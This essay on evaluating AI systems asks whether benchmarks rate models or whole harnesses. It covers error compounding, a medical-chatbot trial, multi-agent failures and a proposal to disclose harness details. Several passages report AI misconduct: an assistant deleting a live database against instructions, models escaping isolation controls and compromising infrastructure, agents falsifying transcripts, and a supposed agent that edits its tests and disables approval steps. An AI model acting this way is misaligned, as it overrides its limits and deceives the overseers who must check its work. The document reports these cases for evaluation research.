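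The 2026 competition on Kaggle, a website for machine-learning contests, was a better test of the March claim about custom harnesses. Entrants had to run an openly available model on one graphics processor for nine hours, without internet access, on games they had never seen. Tufa Labs won with 72.56 per cent, according to Faisal. *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) reports a score of 75.56 on the public leaderboard for a system based on the model Qwen3.8-Flash-Next. The system's agents try short series of moves and save confirmed rules, rejected guesses and useful scripts in files that persist outside the context window.

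Banwait used the same base model under the same limits and scored 16.53. On the public games, Banwait's system had averaged 59.4 per cent in a single pass, on a slightly different measure. Part of the drop may come from having less time per game, but the foundation had warned about this kind of loss. Frieder's result shows that the loss can be avoided, although Frieder also compressed the model and trained it further, so the result is not due to the harness alone.

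A purpose-built system can therefore do well on unfamiliar games of this kind, contrary to what the foundation concluded in March. The foundation's other concern, that such a system would be no better at anything else, still applies. For ARC-AGI-2, an earlier benchmark of static puzzles, Frieder kept the same underlying agent software but designed a different procedure, in which several agents write programs to solve a puzzle and another agent revises their answers.

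## When a system does less than its model

An AI system can also do less than its model, much as a machine made of mature parts can fail. DALL-E 2 produced worse pictures for most users than for skilled prompt writers, and a model that does well on medical exams can be little help to someone who is ill.

### Twenty steps at 98 per cent

Suppose a job has twenty steps, each depending on the one before, and a model gets each step right 98 per cent of the time. If nobody catches its mistakes, the job succeeds only when every step does:

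0.98²⁰ = 0.67

A system whose model gets one step in fifty wrong will fail a 20-step job about a third of the time, if errors are independent and any error makes the job fail. With 100 steps, it would succeed 13 per cent of the time.

Checking the work can prevent most of these failures. Say a check catches a fraction d of the wrong steps, and the model then tries each of those once more, with the same 98 per cent chance. The chance that a step still ends up wrong is

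0.02 × (1 − d) + 0.02 × d × 0.02

where the first term covers the mistakes that the check misses and the second covers the retries that fail.

| Mistakes the check catches | Success over 20 steps | Success over 100 steps |
|---|---|---|
| None | 67% | 13% |
| Half | 81% | 36% |
| Nine in ten | 95% | 79% |
| All | 99% | 96% |

With no check, a better model that got 99 per cent of steps right would finish a twenty-step job 82 per cent of the time. Catching half of the mistakes therefore helps about as much as making half as many.

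The table assumes that the model can repeat a step, which is not always true. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) mentions an AI assistant from the software company Replit that deleted a live database although its instructions forbade it. Even a check immediately after the deletion would have been too late to prevent it.

The calculation also assumes that mistakes are independent. If 98 per cent is the average success rate for each step, the success rate for a twenty-step job could be anywhere from 60 to 98 per cent. It would be 98 per cent if the model misunderstood one job in fifty, got every step of that job wrong and made no other mistakes. It would be 60 per cent if no job contained more than one mistake, since each of the twenty steps would then spoil a different 2 per cent of the jobs. Mistakes with a common cause tend to cluster in the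 same jobs, so 67 per cent may be too low.

An estimate based on per-step success rates may be too optimistic, because testers often measure each step separately and give the model correct inputs. In a long job, the model works from its own earlier output, which may contain errors or omissions. If these lower its success rate to 95 per cent per step, it will finish only 36 per cent of 20-step jobs. Having the model review its work may not catch the errors, because a model that misread the instructions may misread them again.

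### Four kinds of test

Real systems do not consist of twenty identical steps, and testers need to know where a failure comes from. The US Defense Department's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office, CDAO (2024), announced four frameworks for testing AI in May. CDAO's *Test and Evaluation of Evolving AI Systems* (2024) defines what each kind of test evaluates. The right-hand column of the table below applies these definitions to an imaginary model that finds vehicles in drone video.

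| Test | What testers evaluate | Question about the drone |
|---|---|---|
| Model | The model and its data, on measures suited to the system and mission | Does the model find the vehicles in a set of labelled pictures? |
| Systems integration | The model's reliability, functions, compatibility and security within a system | Does it still find them on the drone's own computer, and can the map program read the coordinates? |
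| Human-systems integration | How well the AI helps people understand a situation, decide and act | Does the operator notice when the model marks a tractor as a tank? |
| Operational | Performance on representative missions, against realistic adversaries | Does the unit find vehicles that someone has tried to hide? |

Comparing a model's test results with those of the whole system can show where a fault lies. Suppose the model finds 95 per cent of the vehicles in the original pictures but only 70 per cent after the drone's video link has compressed them. Testing the model alone would have missed this drop. Since the model has not changed, the testers should look at the link, or at how well the model works on compressed pictures.

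The integration test resembles the upper integration readiness levels (IRLs), but those levels have no equivalent of the human-systems test. A DoD manual that took effect in December 2024 added procedures for operational tests of AI-enabled and autonomous systems (DoD, 2024).

One successful demonstration is weaker evidence of readiness for an AI component than for most hardware. Browne and Bailey (2025), in *Rethinking Technological Readiness in the Era of AI Uncertainty*, point out that a model could reach technology readiness level (TRL) 7, with a prototype working in an operational environment, and still fail on inputs unlike its training data. A model trained on pictures of deserts might struggle in a jungle. Browne and Bailey propose five further criteria, including whether the training data suit the mission and whether operators know when to trust the system. They argue from general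 features of AI and do not compare projects that used the criteria with projects that did not.

### People who consulted a medical chatbot

The clearest evidence that performance can be lost between a model and its users comes from *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (Bean, Payne and colleagues, 2026), a randomised study led by Oxford researchers. Three doctors wrote ten scenarios about everyday illness and agreed on the right response to each, from self-care to calling an ambulance. Four other doctors listed the medical conditions relevant to each scenario.

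The researchers then randomly assigned 1,298 adults in the UK to one of four groups. One group consulted GPT-4o, one Llama 3 and one Command R+. The control group could use whatever they would normally use at home, which for most meant a search engine or a trusted website. Participants read up to two scenarios each, chose a response and named the conditions they thought relevant. Each group gave 600 answers.

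Bean and colleagues also gave the scenarios directly to the models.

| | GPT-4o | Llama 3 | Command R+ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model alone named a relevant condition | 94.7% | 99.2% | 90.8% |
| Model mentioned one while talking to a participant | 65.7% | 67.0% | 73.2% |
| Model alone chose the right response | 64.7% | 48.8% | 55.5% |

Participants who used the models named a relevant condition less than 34.5 per cent of the time and chose the right response less than 44.2 per cent of the time. The control group chose the right response about as often, and its odds of naming a relevant condition were 1.76 times as high.

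Information was lost in both directions between participants and models. In 16 of the 30 conversations that the researchers read closely, the participant's first message left out details the model needed, and only seven of those participants supplied more later. This helps explain why the models mentioned a relevant condition in about 69 per cent of conversations, compared with 95 per cent when they were given the whole scenario.

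An even larger loss came after the models made their suggestions. They suggested an average of 2.2 conditions per conversation, of which 34 per cent were correct. Of the conditions participants finally listed, 39 per cent were correct, so participants were only slightly better than chance at picking out the correct suggestions.

The participants and the models were both at fault. Two participants described the symptoms of a brain haemorrhage in very similar words, but one received advice from the model to seek emergency care and the other to lie down in a dark room. The models also chose the wrong response in more than four cases out of ten even when they had the full text.

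Tests without human participants would have missed most of this. When Bean and colleagues replaced the participants with a model playing a patient, the simulated patients named a relevant condition 61 per cent of the time, but their results on a scenario did not predict people's results on it. Exam questions were no better a guide. Models that scored above 80 per cent on questions about a condition sometimes had users who scored below 20 per cent on the matching scenario.

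The study's main limits are that its participants only imagined being ill and its models date from 2024. Newer models would probably do better alone, but Bean and colleagues say it is unclear whether people using them would too. Medical training does not seem to solve the problem. They cite an earlier study in which doctors with a language model diagnosed only slightly better than doctors without one, and both groups did worse than the model alone.

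### Agents that pass work to one another

An agent can also lose information when it hands work to another agent. Cemri and Pan (2025) and their colleagues studied such losses in *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?*, which draws on more than 1,600 records from seven software frameworks for running teams of agents. Experts worked through 150 of the records to develop a list of 14 kinds of failure, in three groups:

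- **System design.** An agent disobeys the task specification, repeats a step or loses the history of the conversation.
- **Misalignment between agents.** An agent restarts the conversation, ignores what another agent has said or fails to ask for clarification.
- **Task verification.** The agents do not properly check the finished work.

For example, if one agent requests "last year's sales" from another, the second agent may have to guess whether that means the calendar year or the financial year. If it guesses wrong and neither agent checks, the report can be wrong even though both agents calculated correctly. This resembles the Mars Climate Orbiter's unit error.

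The list of failures depends on how people connect the agents. *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?* covers agents that share a workspace. *Why Do Agent Teams Fail Across Boundaries?* (2026) covers agents that have different owners and keep some information private. These agents have no shared history to lose, but one may never discover that another could have done the job.

A system can also fail for the simpler reason that its software cannot read the model's output. *MASLab* (2025) examines a system called AgentVerse, in which a model has to propose a team of agents in an exact format. With a small Qwen model, format errors caused 57 per cent of the system's failures on a set of mathematics problems and 53 per cent on a general knowledge test. In those cases the system gave no answer, rather than a wrong one. The researchers chose this example because it was unusually bad.

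### When a team helps

A list of failures cannot show whether one agent would have done better than the team. Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, tested this directly with models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic on six benchmarks. They compared a single agent with four kinds of team:

- independent agents, whose answers a program joins together without comparing them;
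- a centralised team, in which one agent hands out the work and checks the results;
- a decentralised team, whose members debate with one another;
- a hybrid team, which has both a coordinator and some direct discussion.

The single agent and the teams had the same tools, prompts and total computing budget. The table gives the single agent's average score and the relative change for the worst and best kinds of team, so a rise from 40 to 50 per cent would appear as +25 per cent.

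| Benchmark | Single agent | Worst team | Best team |
|---|---|---|---|
| Financial analysis | 35% | +57% | +81% |
| Web research | 32% | −35% | +9% |
| Office tasks | 63% | −11% | +6% |
| Command-line tasks | 34% | −19% | +2% |
| Software repairs | 52% | −15% | −2% |
| Planning in Minecraft | 57% | −70% | −39% |

The change averaged −0.3 per cent across all the benchmarks and teams, but the differences between tasks are more informative. In the financial tasks, one agent could read a company's filings while others looked at regulation and operations, and a coordinator could combine their findings.

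The Minecraft tasks do not divide so well. To make a wall, a single agent looked up the recipe, moved the blocks into place and crafted the wall in three turns. A centralised team assigned the recipe to one agent, the inventory to another and the crafting to a third. Only the third job was necessary, and messages about the other two used up tokens that the team needed for planning.

Kim and colleagues also report that independent agents amplified errors 17.2 times, compared with 4.4 times for centralised teams. These figures estimate the extra work caused by coordination failures, not how often the teams failed tasks. The teams' task failure rates were only about 1.1 to 1.3 times the single agent's.

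Their rule of thumb is that extra agents stop helping once a single agent solves about 45 per cent of the tasks. The rule held for 94 per cent of the model and benchmark combinations they checked in software repair and command-line work. In the table, however, the best team still outperformed a single agent that solved 63 per cent of the office tasks. The statistical effect behind the threshold is also uncertain once the analysis accounts for having only six benchmarks.

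The equal budgets make the comparison fair, but they limit what it can show about large teams. Each trial used about 4,800 reasoning tokens, whereas OpenAI's Navier–Stokes agents used around 13 million each. Dividing a small budget among several agents leaves each with few tokens for reasoning. A company willing to pay more for a team doesn't have to divide a fixed budget, although the cost can rise quickly. *When the Mythical Man-Month Meets Agentic Web Systems* (2026) reports that in building web applications, token use per agent was lowest with about eight agents, while total use grew with every agent added.

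### Code that passes its tests

A system can also pass a benchmark but produce unwanted work. Coding benchmarks usually accept a change if it passes a set of automated tests. A software project's maintainers also want readable code, documentation and new tests before they merge a change into the project.

*Research Update* (2025), by METR, a research group that evaluates AI models, tested Claude 3.7 Sonnet in a basic harness on 18 real tasks from two large open-source projects. The model passed the original programmers' tests 38 per cent of the time. METR's staff then reviewed 15 of its changes, including four that had passed, and judged that none could be merged as it stood. All four passing changes had too few tests of their own, three had poor documentation and one did not do the job correctly. The reviewers estimated that fixing these four would take an average of 26 minutes each. People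 had needed 1.3 hours for the average task, so the model's work could still have saved time.

In a larger follow-up, METR's *Many SWE-bench-passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026), four maintainers from three projects reviewed 296 changes by five models without knowing who or what had written them. They also reviewed 47 human-written changes that the projects had already merged. The maintainers accepted only 68 per cent of these, so METR scaled its scores to make a 68 per cent acceptance rate equal 100. A model whose changes they accepted 34 per cent of the time would score 50.

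Even after this adjustment, the maintainers would have rejected roughly half of the AI changes that passed the tests. The models' average score was 24 points lower under the maintainers' review than under automatic grading. Some changes had messy code, while others broke other code or failed to fix the original problem.

METR does not conclude that the models were incapable of better work. Each had a single attempt, while a human programmer would usually get comments and revise. Better prompts might also have helped, because the harness did not tell the models what each maintainer would object to. The newest model in the study was Claude Sonnet 4.5, so the gap may differ for late-2026 models.

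### The same task five times

Average scores also leave out whether a system will do the same thing tomorrow. Rabanser and colleagues ran 15 models, released between early 2024 and mid-2026, five times on each task in two benchmarks. One was GAIA, the general-assistant test from Starace's study, and the other was τ-bench, which simulates customer service. They measured consistency with the formula

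consistency = the average over all tasks of (2p − 1)²

where p is the share of runs in which the agent succeeds at a task. An agent that always succeeds or always fails at a task scores 1 for it, and one that succeeds in four runs out of five scores 0.36.

Two agents with the same 80 per cent average can therefore be very different to work with. If one always solves the same 80 per cent of tasks, its owner can learn which tasks to give it. If the other has an 80 per cent chance of solving each task, it will solve any particular task five times in a row only 33 per cent of the time.

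Rabanser and colleagues found that consistency remained low even in recent models, and that smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones. The study's overall reliability score rose moderately on τ-bench over the two years and hardly at all on GAIA. Rewording an instruction without changing its meaning still caused some models to fail. But most models handled tool errors and changes in data format well, and recent models broke the rules of the customer service tasks less often.

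These results come from one harness per benchmark, and only 26 of the τ-bench tasks were free of known errors. A harness that checked its answers might have produced steadier results with the same models.

How much a system's inconsistency matters depends on whether someone reviews its work. Rabanser and colleagues point out that an agent that fails unpredictably on 10 per cent of tasks may be a useful assistant to someone who checks everything it does. The same agent would be unacceptable if it issued refunds by itself.

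### What a better model would fix

The most direct way to find out whether a model is responsible for a failure is to replace only the model. METR's follow-up came close to this by running all five models on the same tasks in the same kind of harness. Claude 4 Opus passed the maintainers' review hardly more often than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, but more of its rejected changes failed only on code quality. Claude Sonnet 4.5 then improved mainly in code quality. Newer models had therefore begun to meet standards that the benchmark did not test.

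The table sorts examples by where the failure arises. The last column is a judgement based on the studies above, not a measurement.

| Source | Example | Would a better model remove it? |
|---|---|---|
| Model | It chooses the wrong response from a complete description | Usually |
| Connection | The next program cannot read the format of its answer | Often, though a more tolerant program would also work |
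| Connection | The harness deletes history that the model needs | Rarely |
| User | A patient leaves out an important symptom | Partly, if the model asks about it |
| User | A patient ignores a correct suggestion | Partly, if the model explains it more clearly |
| Setting | A project has standards that the task does not mention | Only if the model can find or infer them |
| Setting | Nobody can undo a mistaken action | No, but the mistake would happen less often |

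"User error" can be a misleading name for the failures in the rows about users. Doctors do not expect patients to know which symptoms matter, so they ask. A chatbot that did this well would prevent some of the failures in Bean and colleagues' study, even if its medical knowledge stayed the same. Exam questions do not test this skill because they supply all the facts.

A few failures have no single source. *The Ineliminable Anchor* (2026) notes that accidents can arise from interactions among controllers that all work as designed. For example, two online shops might each use a pricing agent instructed to charge slightly less than the other shop. Both agents could read the prices correctly and follow their instructions, and within a day both shops could be selling at a loss. A test of either agent alone would find nothing wrong.

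## Whether to rate the model, the system or both

An AI system can do more or less than the model inside it, so an AGI level may not describe the AI that people actually use. A critic could put the case against the level schemes like this:

1. People read an AGI level as a statement of what AI can do now.
2. What AI can do depends on the whole system, including the harness, the tools and the users.
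3. The schemes rate the model.
4. The levels are therefore misleading.

### How people read a level

Morris and colleagues wanted their levels to help people communicate "where we are along the path to AGI". They expected policymakers and regulators to use the levels, much as people use the levels of driving automation to discuss self-driving cars. They also predicted that level 2, "Competent AGI", might bring rapid change to society and that level 3 would probably bring job losses. These predictions make little sense unless a level is related to the work that AI can do.

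This is evidence of how the designers expected people to use the scheme, but readers of a news story may understand a level differently. "What AI can do now" could mean what it has done once in a laboratory, what a product on sale can do, or what ordinary users get from that product. DALL-E 2 was at level 3 judged by its best pictures, and perhaps at level 2 judged by what most users got from it.

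### How much depends on the system

Wiedmann, Girrbach and colleagues (2026), in *Agents Are Systems, Not Models*, tested how much an agent's setup affects its results. In most of their tasks, the agent had to find and run a specialist model, such as one that estimates a galaxy's redshift from images. For each of four tasks, they tested 432 combinations of prompt information, reasoning method, instructions to check the answer, time limit and model size.

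The information given to the agent had the largest effect, ahead of the time limit and the model's size. Some agents received only the task, while others received a complete recipe for it. Extra time helped only if the agent had enough information or a capable enough model to use it. Telling the agent to check its work hardly changed how it checked, but giving it a checking tool did.

This supports the claim that ability depends on the system. However, all three models came from the same family, and a wider range of models might have made more difference. A complete recipe is also a lot of human help.

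The effect of a harness is easy to exaggerate. *Towards Portable Specification of the Agent Harness* (Gertler, Novelli and Floridi, 2026) cites a sixfold difference between two harnesses that ran Claude Opus 4.5 on a test of mobile app development. The harnesses scored 2 and 12 per cent on 50 tasks, a difference of five tasks.

Some gains in measured performance have little to do with ability. *What Does a Harness Repair?* (2026) examines an automated search that seemed to have found a much better harness for a small model. Later checks showed that the original harness had not extracted an answer from any of the model's 556 responses. The software had also been sending the model the correct answers. Switching off the model's reasoning, which the search had never tried, worked about as well or better and used less than half the tokens.

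### What the schemes leave out

None of the main schemes rates only bare models, so the claim that they rate the model is false as stated. But most of them do not require testers to name the system they rated, and people then attach the level to a model's name.

A readiness level can mislead readers who assume a different system from the one the testers used. It may make AI look worse than it is if the testers used a poor harness, or better than it is if they used a harness that few customers have.

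A harness changes an AI's level only if it moves the AI across a threshold, however large or small its effect. A harness that takes an AI from the 55th percentile to the 85th on a task leaves it at "Competent", but one that takes it from the 49th to the 51st moves it up a level. Testers therefore need to be most careful about the harness when an AI is close to a threshold.

### Potential and its conditions

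A defender of the schemes might reply that a level describes potential, as Morris and colleagues intended. On this view, a bad harness or a confusing interface is a problem with one product and should not lower the AI's rating.

But anyone who says that a model could do a task must have some harness, budget and amount of human help in mind. A system that succeeds has shown that it can do the task, but if it fails, the same model might still succeed in a better harness. GPT-5.6 Sol's score on the public ARC-AGI-3 games nearly tripled without any change to its weights. A test result is therefore closer to a minimum for the model than to its full potential. This matters most for dangerous abilities, where testers want to know the most a model could do and have to work hard to elicit it.

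A harness can also change what a model tends to do. Gertler and colleagues describe an incident in July 2026 in which OpenAI's models got past isolation controls during internal cybersecurity tests and compromised parts of the company's research infrastructure, as well as some systems belonging to others. OpenAI later developed a test for this behaviour. In preliminary results, the measured tendency to attack systems outside the task could be more than 100 times lower with a production harness and prompt than in the research setup. The figure applies only to that test, but a rating of potential would leave out the difference.

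### Human skill in the harness

Another objection, which ARC Prize also raised, is that a high score partly measures the skill of the harness's designers. If an AI scores 90 per cent with its tools and 45 per cent without them, *From Checklists to Clusters* (2025) credits it with 45 per cent and calls the rest "scaffold-dependence".

The paper also proposes testing the AI with all its tools, then with weaker ones, then with none. If the scores fall but the AI keeps a similar pattern of strengths and weaknesses, the tools were probably supporting abilities it already had. If the pattern changes a great deal, the tools were probably hiding a gap in its abilities.

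This is a useful way to find out what the tools contribute, but 45 per cent is not the only correct score, because a customer who always has the tools gets the 90 per cent. Many accountants would also do badly without a spreadsheet, but we don't usually conclude that they are bad at accounting.

Harnesses are also becoming harder to attribute entirely to people. *Self-Harness* (2026) describes harnesses that propose changes to themselves after failed tasks and keep only those that pass a check for lost performance. Scores rose in all nine combinations of model and benchmark, including on tasks that the search had not used. The largest gain was on AppWorld, a benchmark set in simulated apps, where GLM-5 rose from 44.4 to 85.0 per cent. The software made these improvements using tools and a search method that people still supplied.

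Recording the help a harness gives a model is more informative than banning it. A harness can include both a place to store notes and a set of worked solutions, but only the worked solutions give the model the answers.

### Harnesses that keep changing

Companies can update a harness every week, while a model's weights stay the same until the next version, so the model seems the better thing to rate. *Claw-Eval* (2026), a benchmark for agents, uses its own fixed harness because nobody can reproduce a score from a commercial harness after the company has changed it. All 14 models run with the same code, with no special prompts or retry rules for any of them. The harness accepted 96.7 per cent of their tool requests, so on average its format was not much of an obstacle.

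A fixed harness makes the results repeatable, but the ranking may still depend on which harness the testers chose. *The Harness Is the Model* (2026) compares four models in five harnesses on 156 cases about banking conduct rules. Averaged over the models, accuracy varied only from 87.3 to 92.1 per cent between harnesses. But Qwen3.8-Flash-Next ranked first in the harness where a reviewer checked its work, with 93.6 per cent, and last in the one where it had to search for the bank's policy, with 82.1 per cent. The other models' scores were close enough that chance could explain some of the changes in rank.

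Frequent updates are a good reason to give a rating a version number and date, but a weaker reason to leave the harness out of it, because the updates can change what customers get.

### Models that absorb their harnesses

The distinction between model and system may stop mattering if each new model learns to do what its predecessor's harness did. In *Beyond the Model*, Hu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) found some support for this by running ten open-weight models in two harnesses, mini-SWE-agent and the more elaborate OpenCode. On 300 bug repairs, OpenCode's lead over mini-SWE-agent was about 6 points with the weakest Qwen model and 2.7 with the strongest.

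The pattern was different on ProgramBench, where an agent has to write a whole program from scratch. Only the newest models consistently did better in OpenCode. OpenCode's lead on the full benchmark was 8.8 points with Qwen3.7-Max and 7.3 with DeepSeek-V4-Pro. Hu and colleagues suggest that developers may have trained recent models specifically on bug repairs, which would make a harness less necessary for that kind of task.

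In *LongHarness Bench*, Pham, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) found that weaker models tended to gain more from a harness on four tests of reasoning over long texts. Qwen3.8-27B rose from 0 per cent without a harness to 38.5 with its best one, while GPT-5.6 Sol rose from 60 to 68. But a model that scores zero without a harness cannot score lower with one. *Harness Leverage Across Model Size* (2026) warns about such floor and ceiling effects in its comparison of five harnesses on small models. One harness failed with models of every size, which made harnesses seem to matter more as models grew. Two others scored perfectly on 11 of 18 tasks with the largest model, which made the best harness's lead seem to shrink.

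A level published this year is meant to describe this year's AI, even if models eventually do everything their harnesses do now. Training also can't give a model some of the things a harness provides, such as yesterday's bank transactions or permission to edit a shop's website.

### Where the comparison with engineering fails

Technology readiness levels (TRLs) are based on what engineers have proven, and AGI levels on how well an AI performs. A simple rule-based phone menu that has worked for years could be at TRL 9 but only be a level 1 narrow AI. An AI could also reach level 5 without leaving the laboratory.

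Morris and colleagues deliberately left out whether a system works in practice, so it would be unfair to criticise an AGI level for not showing this. Someone who wants to know both how capable a system is and whether it works in practice needs two ratings. Burnell and colleagues also keep the two kinds of test apart. They expect tests of mental abilities to help explain why a system fails, and tests on real work to help a company decide whether to use it.

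Integration readiness levels (IRLs) fit AI even less well, because they can record that a connection works but not how much it helps. They help engineers find losses where two parts meet, such as a missing unit or a damaged message. A harness can cause such losses, but it can also let a model do more. *Understanding the Benefits of Scaffolds through Computational Separations* (2026) gives three possible reasons. Repeated calls may let a model handle problems that are too complex for a single call, a harness may correct errors, or it may divide a task into sensible parts.

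A part of a harness can work as intended and still make the system worse, so testing the part alone can miss the problem. Hu and colleagues added a component that shortens the history to mini-SWE-agent. It cut prompt tokens by 54 per cent for Qwen3.7-Max and 77 per cent for DeepSeek-V4-Pro, but their scores on ProgramBench fell by 4.9 and 3.9 points. The scores probably fell because the shorter history left out requirements the models needed later.

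Ordinary machines also gain abilities from how their parts are connected. A heater and a thermostat can keep a room at 20 degrees, which neither can do alone. Zhang and colleagues similarly describe a harness as a controller that uses feedback to correct the model. The problem is therefore using IRLs to measure ability, and engineers have other ways to test how well a control system performs.

NASA gives a system the lowest rating among its parts. This practice suits a spacecraft with one unproven valve that nothing else can replace, but it would underrate an AI system whose model reliably uses a calculator to make up for poor arithmetic.

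The engineers' habit of recording exactly what they tested, and under what conditions, is easier to apply to AI models because it doesn't depend on whether the connections add or reduce ability.

### Three tasks and two harnesses

Suppose a scheme covers three tasks and rates an AI "Competent" if it reaches the 50th percentile of skilled adults on at least two of them. Testers run one model by itself and in two harnesses. Harness A has tools for writing reports, and harness B has tools for analysing data.

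| Setup | Reports | Data analysis | Negotiation | Tasks passed | Competent? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bare model | 40 | 45 | 30 | 0 | No |
| Harness A | 92 | 45 | 35 | 1 | No |
| Harness B | 40 | 75 | 30 | 1 | No |
| Best score for each task | 92 | 75 | 35 | 2 | Yes |

Every setup the testers ran falls short. The last row passes, but it combines results from two different systems. If a company published those three scores under the model's name, readers might reasonably conclude that they could buy a Competent AI, although nobody has built one.

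Someone could build it by adding a program that sends reports to harness A and data analysis to harness B. The new system would have to classify each task without human help. If it sometimes sent a task to the wrong harness, its scores would be lower than those in the last row, possibly low enough to fail. Someone would have to build and test the system to find out whether it passes.

A range of scores can also mislead readers. The model scores between 40 and 92 on reports and between 45 and 75 on data analysis, but no single setup reaches both 92 and 75. The testers need to publish each setup's score on every task. An average would also hide failures, since harness A averages 57 but fails two tasks out of three.

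In Pham and colleagues' tests, harnesses also raised some of GPT-5.6 Sol's scores and lowered others. The four tasks were to find people who met several conditions, spot contradictory memos, trace the steps of a computation and match programs that do the same thing. Without a harness, the model got 58, 44, 94 and 44 per cent right, respectively. Mini-SWE-agent raised the score on the memos to 100 per cent but lowered the score on finding people to 42. OpenCode raised the tracing score slightly, to 96 per cent, but lowered the score on the memos to 10 and on matching programs to 0. The ReAct harness produced the best score on matching programs, 52 per cent.

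If the pass mark were 50 per cent on every task, all five setups that Pham and colleagues tried would fail. Taking the best result for each task would give a pass, with an average of at least 76.5 per cent, compared with 68 per cent for the best single setup. A program that chose the right harness for each task might achieve this, but they did not test one.

### Four ways to report a rating

The table compares four ways to deal with the problem.

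| What testers rate | What it reveals | What it hides | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every model in one fixed harness | How the models compare in that harness | What each could do in a harness that suits it better | Lowest |
| A named model in a named harness | How well that particular system works | How much of the result comes from the model | Low for one system, but each new pair needs its own test |
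| One model in several harnesses | How far the result depends on the harness | What it could do in harnesses outside the sample | Rises with each harness |
| The model, the connections and the system separately | Where the ability comes from and where the system loses it | How the parts affect one another, unless testers also vary them together | Highest |

A fixed harness suits researchers who want to compare models cheaply. Its main weakness is that the choice of harness can favour some models, as it did in ARC Prize's standard test. Zhang and colleagues accept fixed harnesses but want testers to describe them in full.

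Customers need a rating for **a named pair** of model and harness, because they use complete systems. For coding agents, Vats and Golev recommend reporting results this way, along with the tokens used per solved task, the number of turns in which the agent did nothing useful and the kinds of failure. In their tests, OpenHands was more likely than the other two harnesses to submit a wrong solution, while OpenCode more often ran out of time. Both patterns appeared with two models. A programmer would need to review OpenHands' work more carefully, even if the harnesses solved the same number of tasks.

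**Several harnesses** give better evidence about the model, but testers may need a lot of them. Averaging over k harnesses reduces the effect of interactions, in which a harness suits some models better than others. With many tasks, Hardy and colleagues' formula for the reliability of the ranking becomes roughly

reliability = model variance / (model variance + interaction variance / k)

The estimate for Online Mind2Web, where harnesses agreed least about the ranking, implies that the interaction variance is about 5.6 times the model variance. Testers would need 17 harnesses to reach a reliability of 0.75 on that benchmark, though the estimate is so uncertain that the number could be anywhere from 3 to about 750. On CORE-Bench Hard, one harness would be enough. Testers could at least run a small trial to find out which of the two a benchmark is more like before they spend much money on it.

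AGI levels also need a wide range of tasks, which adds to the cost. Hardy and colleagues put the cost of running all nine benchmarks on the leaderboard they studied at more than $47,000, and estimate that distributing tasks more evenly would give similar reliability for about $19,000. Spreading a fixed number of tasks over nine benchmarks instead of one would raise the ranking's projected reliability from about 0.44 to 0.75. Smaller experiments can be cheap, such as Zhang and colleagues' grid of three models and three harnesses, which cost about $216.

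**Separate ratings** are the closest equivalent to using TRLs, IRLs and a test of the complete machine. Testers could rate the model in a common harness and the system on the work it is meant to do. For the connections, Zhang and colleagues propose three measures, although they did not apply them in their own experiment:

- the share of detected errors from which the agent gets back to useful work within a set number of steps;
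- the share of the relevant files, tests and requirements that are still in the model's prompt at each step;
- the number of steps between the harness detecting an error and the model receiving information it can use to correct it.

These measures could help a developer find out why a good model performs badly. But combining them with the other ratings into one number would require a better method than the system readiness level, which hides low ratings by averaging them with higher ones. Separate ratings also cannot fully show how much the model and the harness each contribute, because the harness's value depends on the model inside it.

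It would help to state how much of the work the harness does. *The Double Measurement Confound in Agent Benchmarks* defines three settings. In the first, the harness makes all the important decisions. In the second, the model decides only whether to retry or skip after an error. In the third, the model does everything. The choice of setting can hide large differences between models, as it did in the paper's test with trade records.

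The most practical way to assign a public AGI level is probably to rate a named and dated system and report the same model's result in a common harness beside it. Two results take much less work to produce than a full set of separate ratings, and readers who see a large gap between them would know not to credit the model with everything the system did. ARC Prize already publishes scores this way for some models. A company that only wants to buy a coding agent can skip the common harness and test the products on its own work.

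### What testers should disclose

Zhang and colleagues propose that every agent benchmark result come with a Harness Card. It would describe where the agent runs and for how long, its tools, what it sees and remembers, when it retries or stops, what it logs, how it checks its work, and what it has permission to do. The card for their fullest harness lists a prompt limit of 32,000 tokens and says the agent can go back at most three saved checkpoints. They also recommend testing at least two models in at least two harnesses, so readers can see whether the ranking changes.

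A card that describes a product at release can go out of date during a single task. Gertler and colleagues imagine an agent that edits a test to accept incomplete work, gives a new tool permission to change files, and turns off that tool's approval step. Each change might look minor, but together they leave the agent with more power and weaker checks. The model's name and the product's version number would stay the same.

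Their proposal therefore covers the harness at release and during each run. It divides the harness into eight components: planning, context and memory, tools, standing instructions, isolation from other systems, permissions, checks and logs, and the software that handles retries and timeouts. Developers would record what they released, which parts may change, the setup at the start of a run, any important changes during it, and the setup and result at the end. They would not have to publish source code or private prompts, which should make the proposal more acceptable to companies.

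An agent that can edit its harness might also be able to edit the record of its actions. An independent investigation of the July incident at OpenAI found that agents had falsified small parts of about 7 per cent of the transcripts it examined, so that the recorded commands differed from those the agents had run. Gertler and colleagues want the record kept where the agent cannot change it and compared with separate observations of what the system did.

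A similar template called HarnessCard, which is separate from Zhang and colleagues' card, describes a harness once, at publication. Rollout cards, another such proposal, preserve the records of an evaluation, including changes made during it. Gertler and colleagues suggest that their records could extend either format.

None of the laws that Gertler and colleagues examined requires a common record of the harness. The EU's AI Act requires technical documentation and automatic logs for high-risk systems, and laws in Colorado, South Korea and California impose other documentation or transparency duties. Gertler and colleagues expect most of the pressure to disclose to come from leaderboards that require disclosure for entry and from large customers that require it before they buy. They based the eight components mainly on coding agents, so the list may need to change for other kinds of work.

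### When to test again

Gertler and colleagues call a change "material" if it alters any of the eight components, the model, or the ability to keep and reverse changes. They use this definition to decide what to record. It would be too strict a rule for when to repeat a full evaluation, because even a small edit to the standing instructions would count. The harness that Liu and Han mention could have needed 35 full evaluations under such a rule, although its 35 releases brought no significant gain.

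A more practical rule would be to record every material change and run a small test after any that could plausibly affect the result, such as a new model, a different way of shortening the history, new tools or wider permissions. A full evaluation makes sense if the small test shows a clear difference or the system was already close to a threshold. Moving the system to a new kind of work also calls for new tests, much as NASA lowers the rating of proven equipment when engineers put it into a new design.

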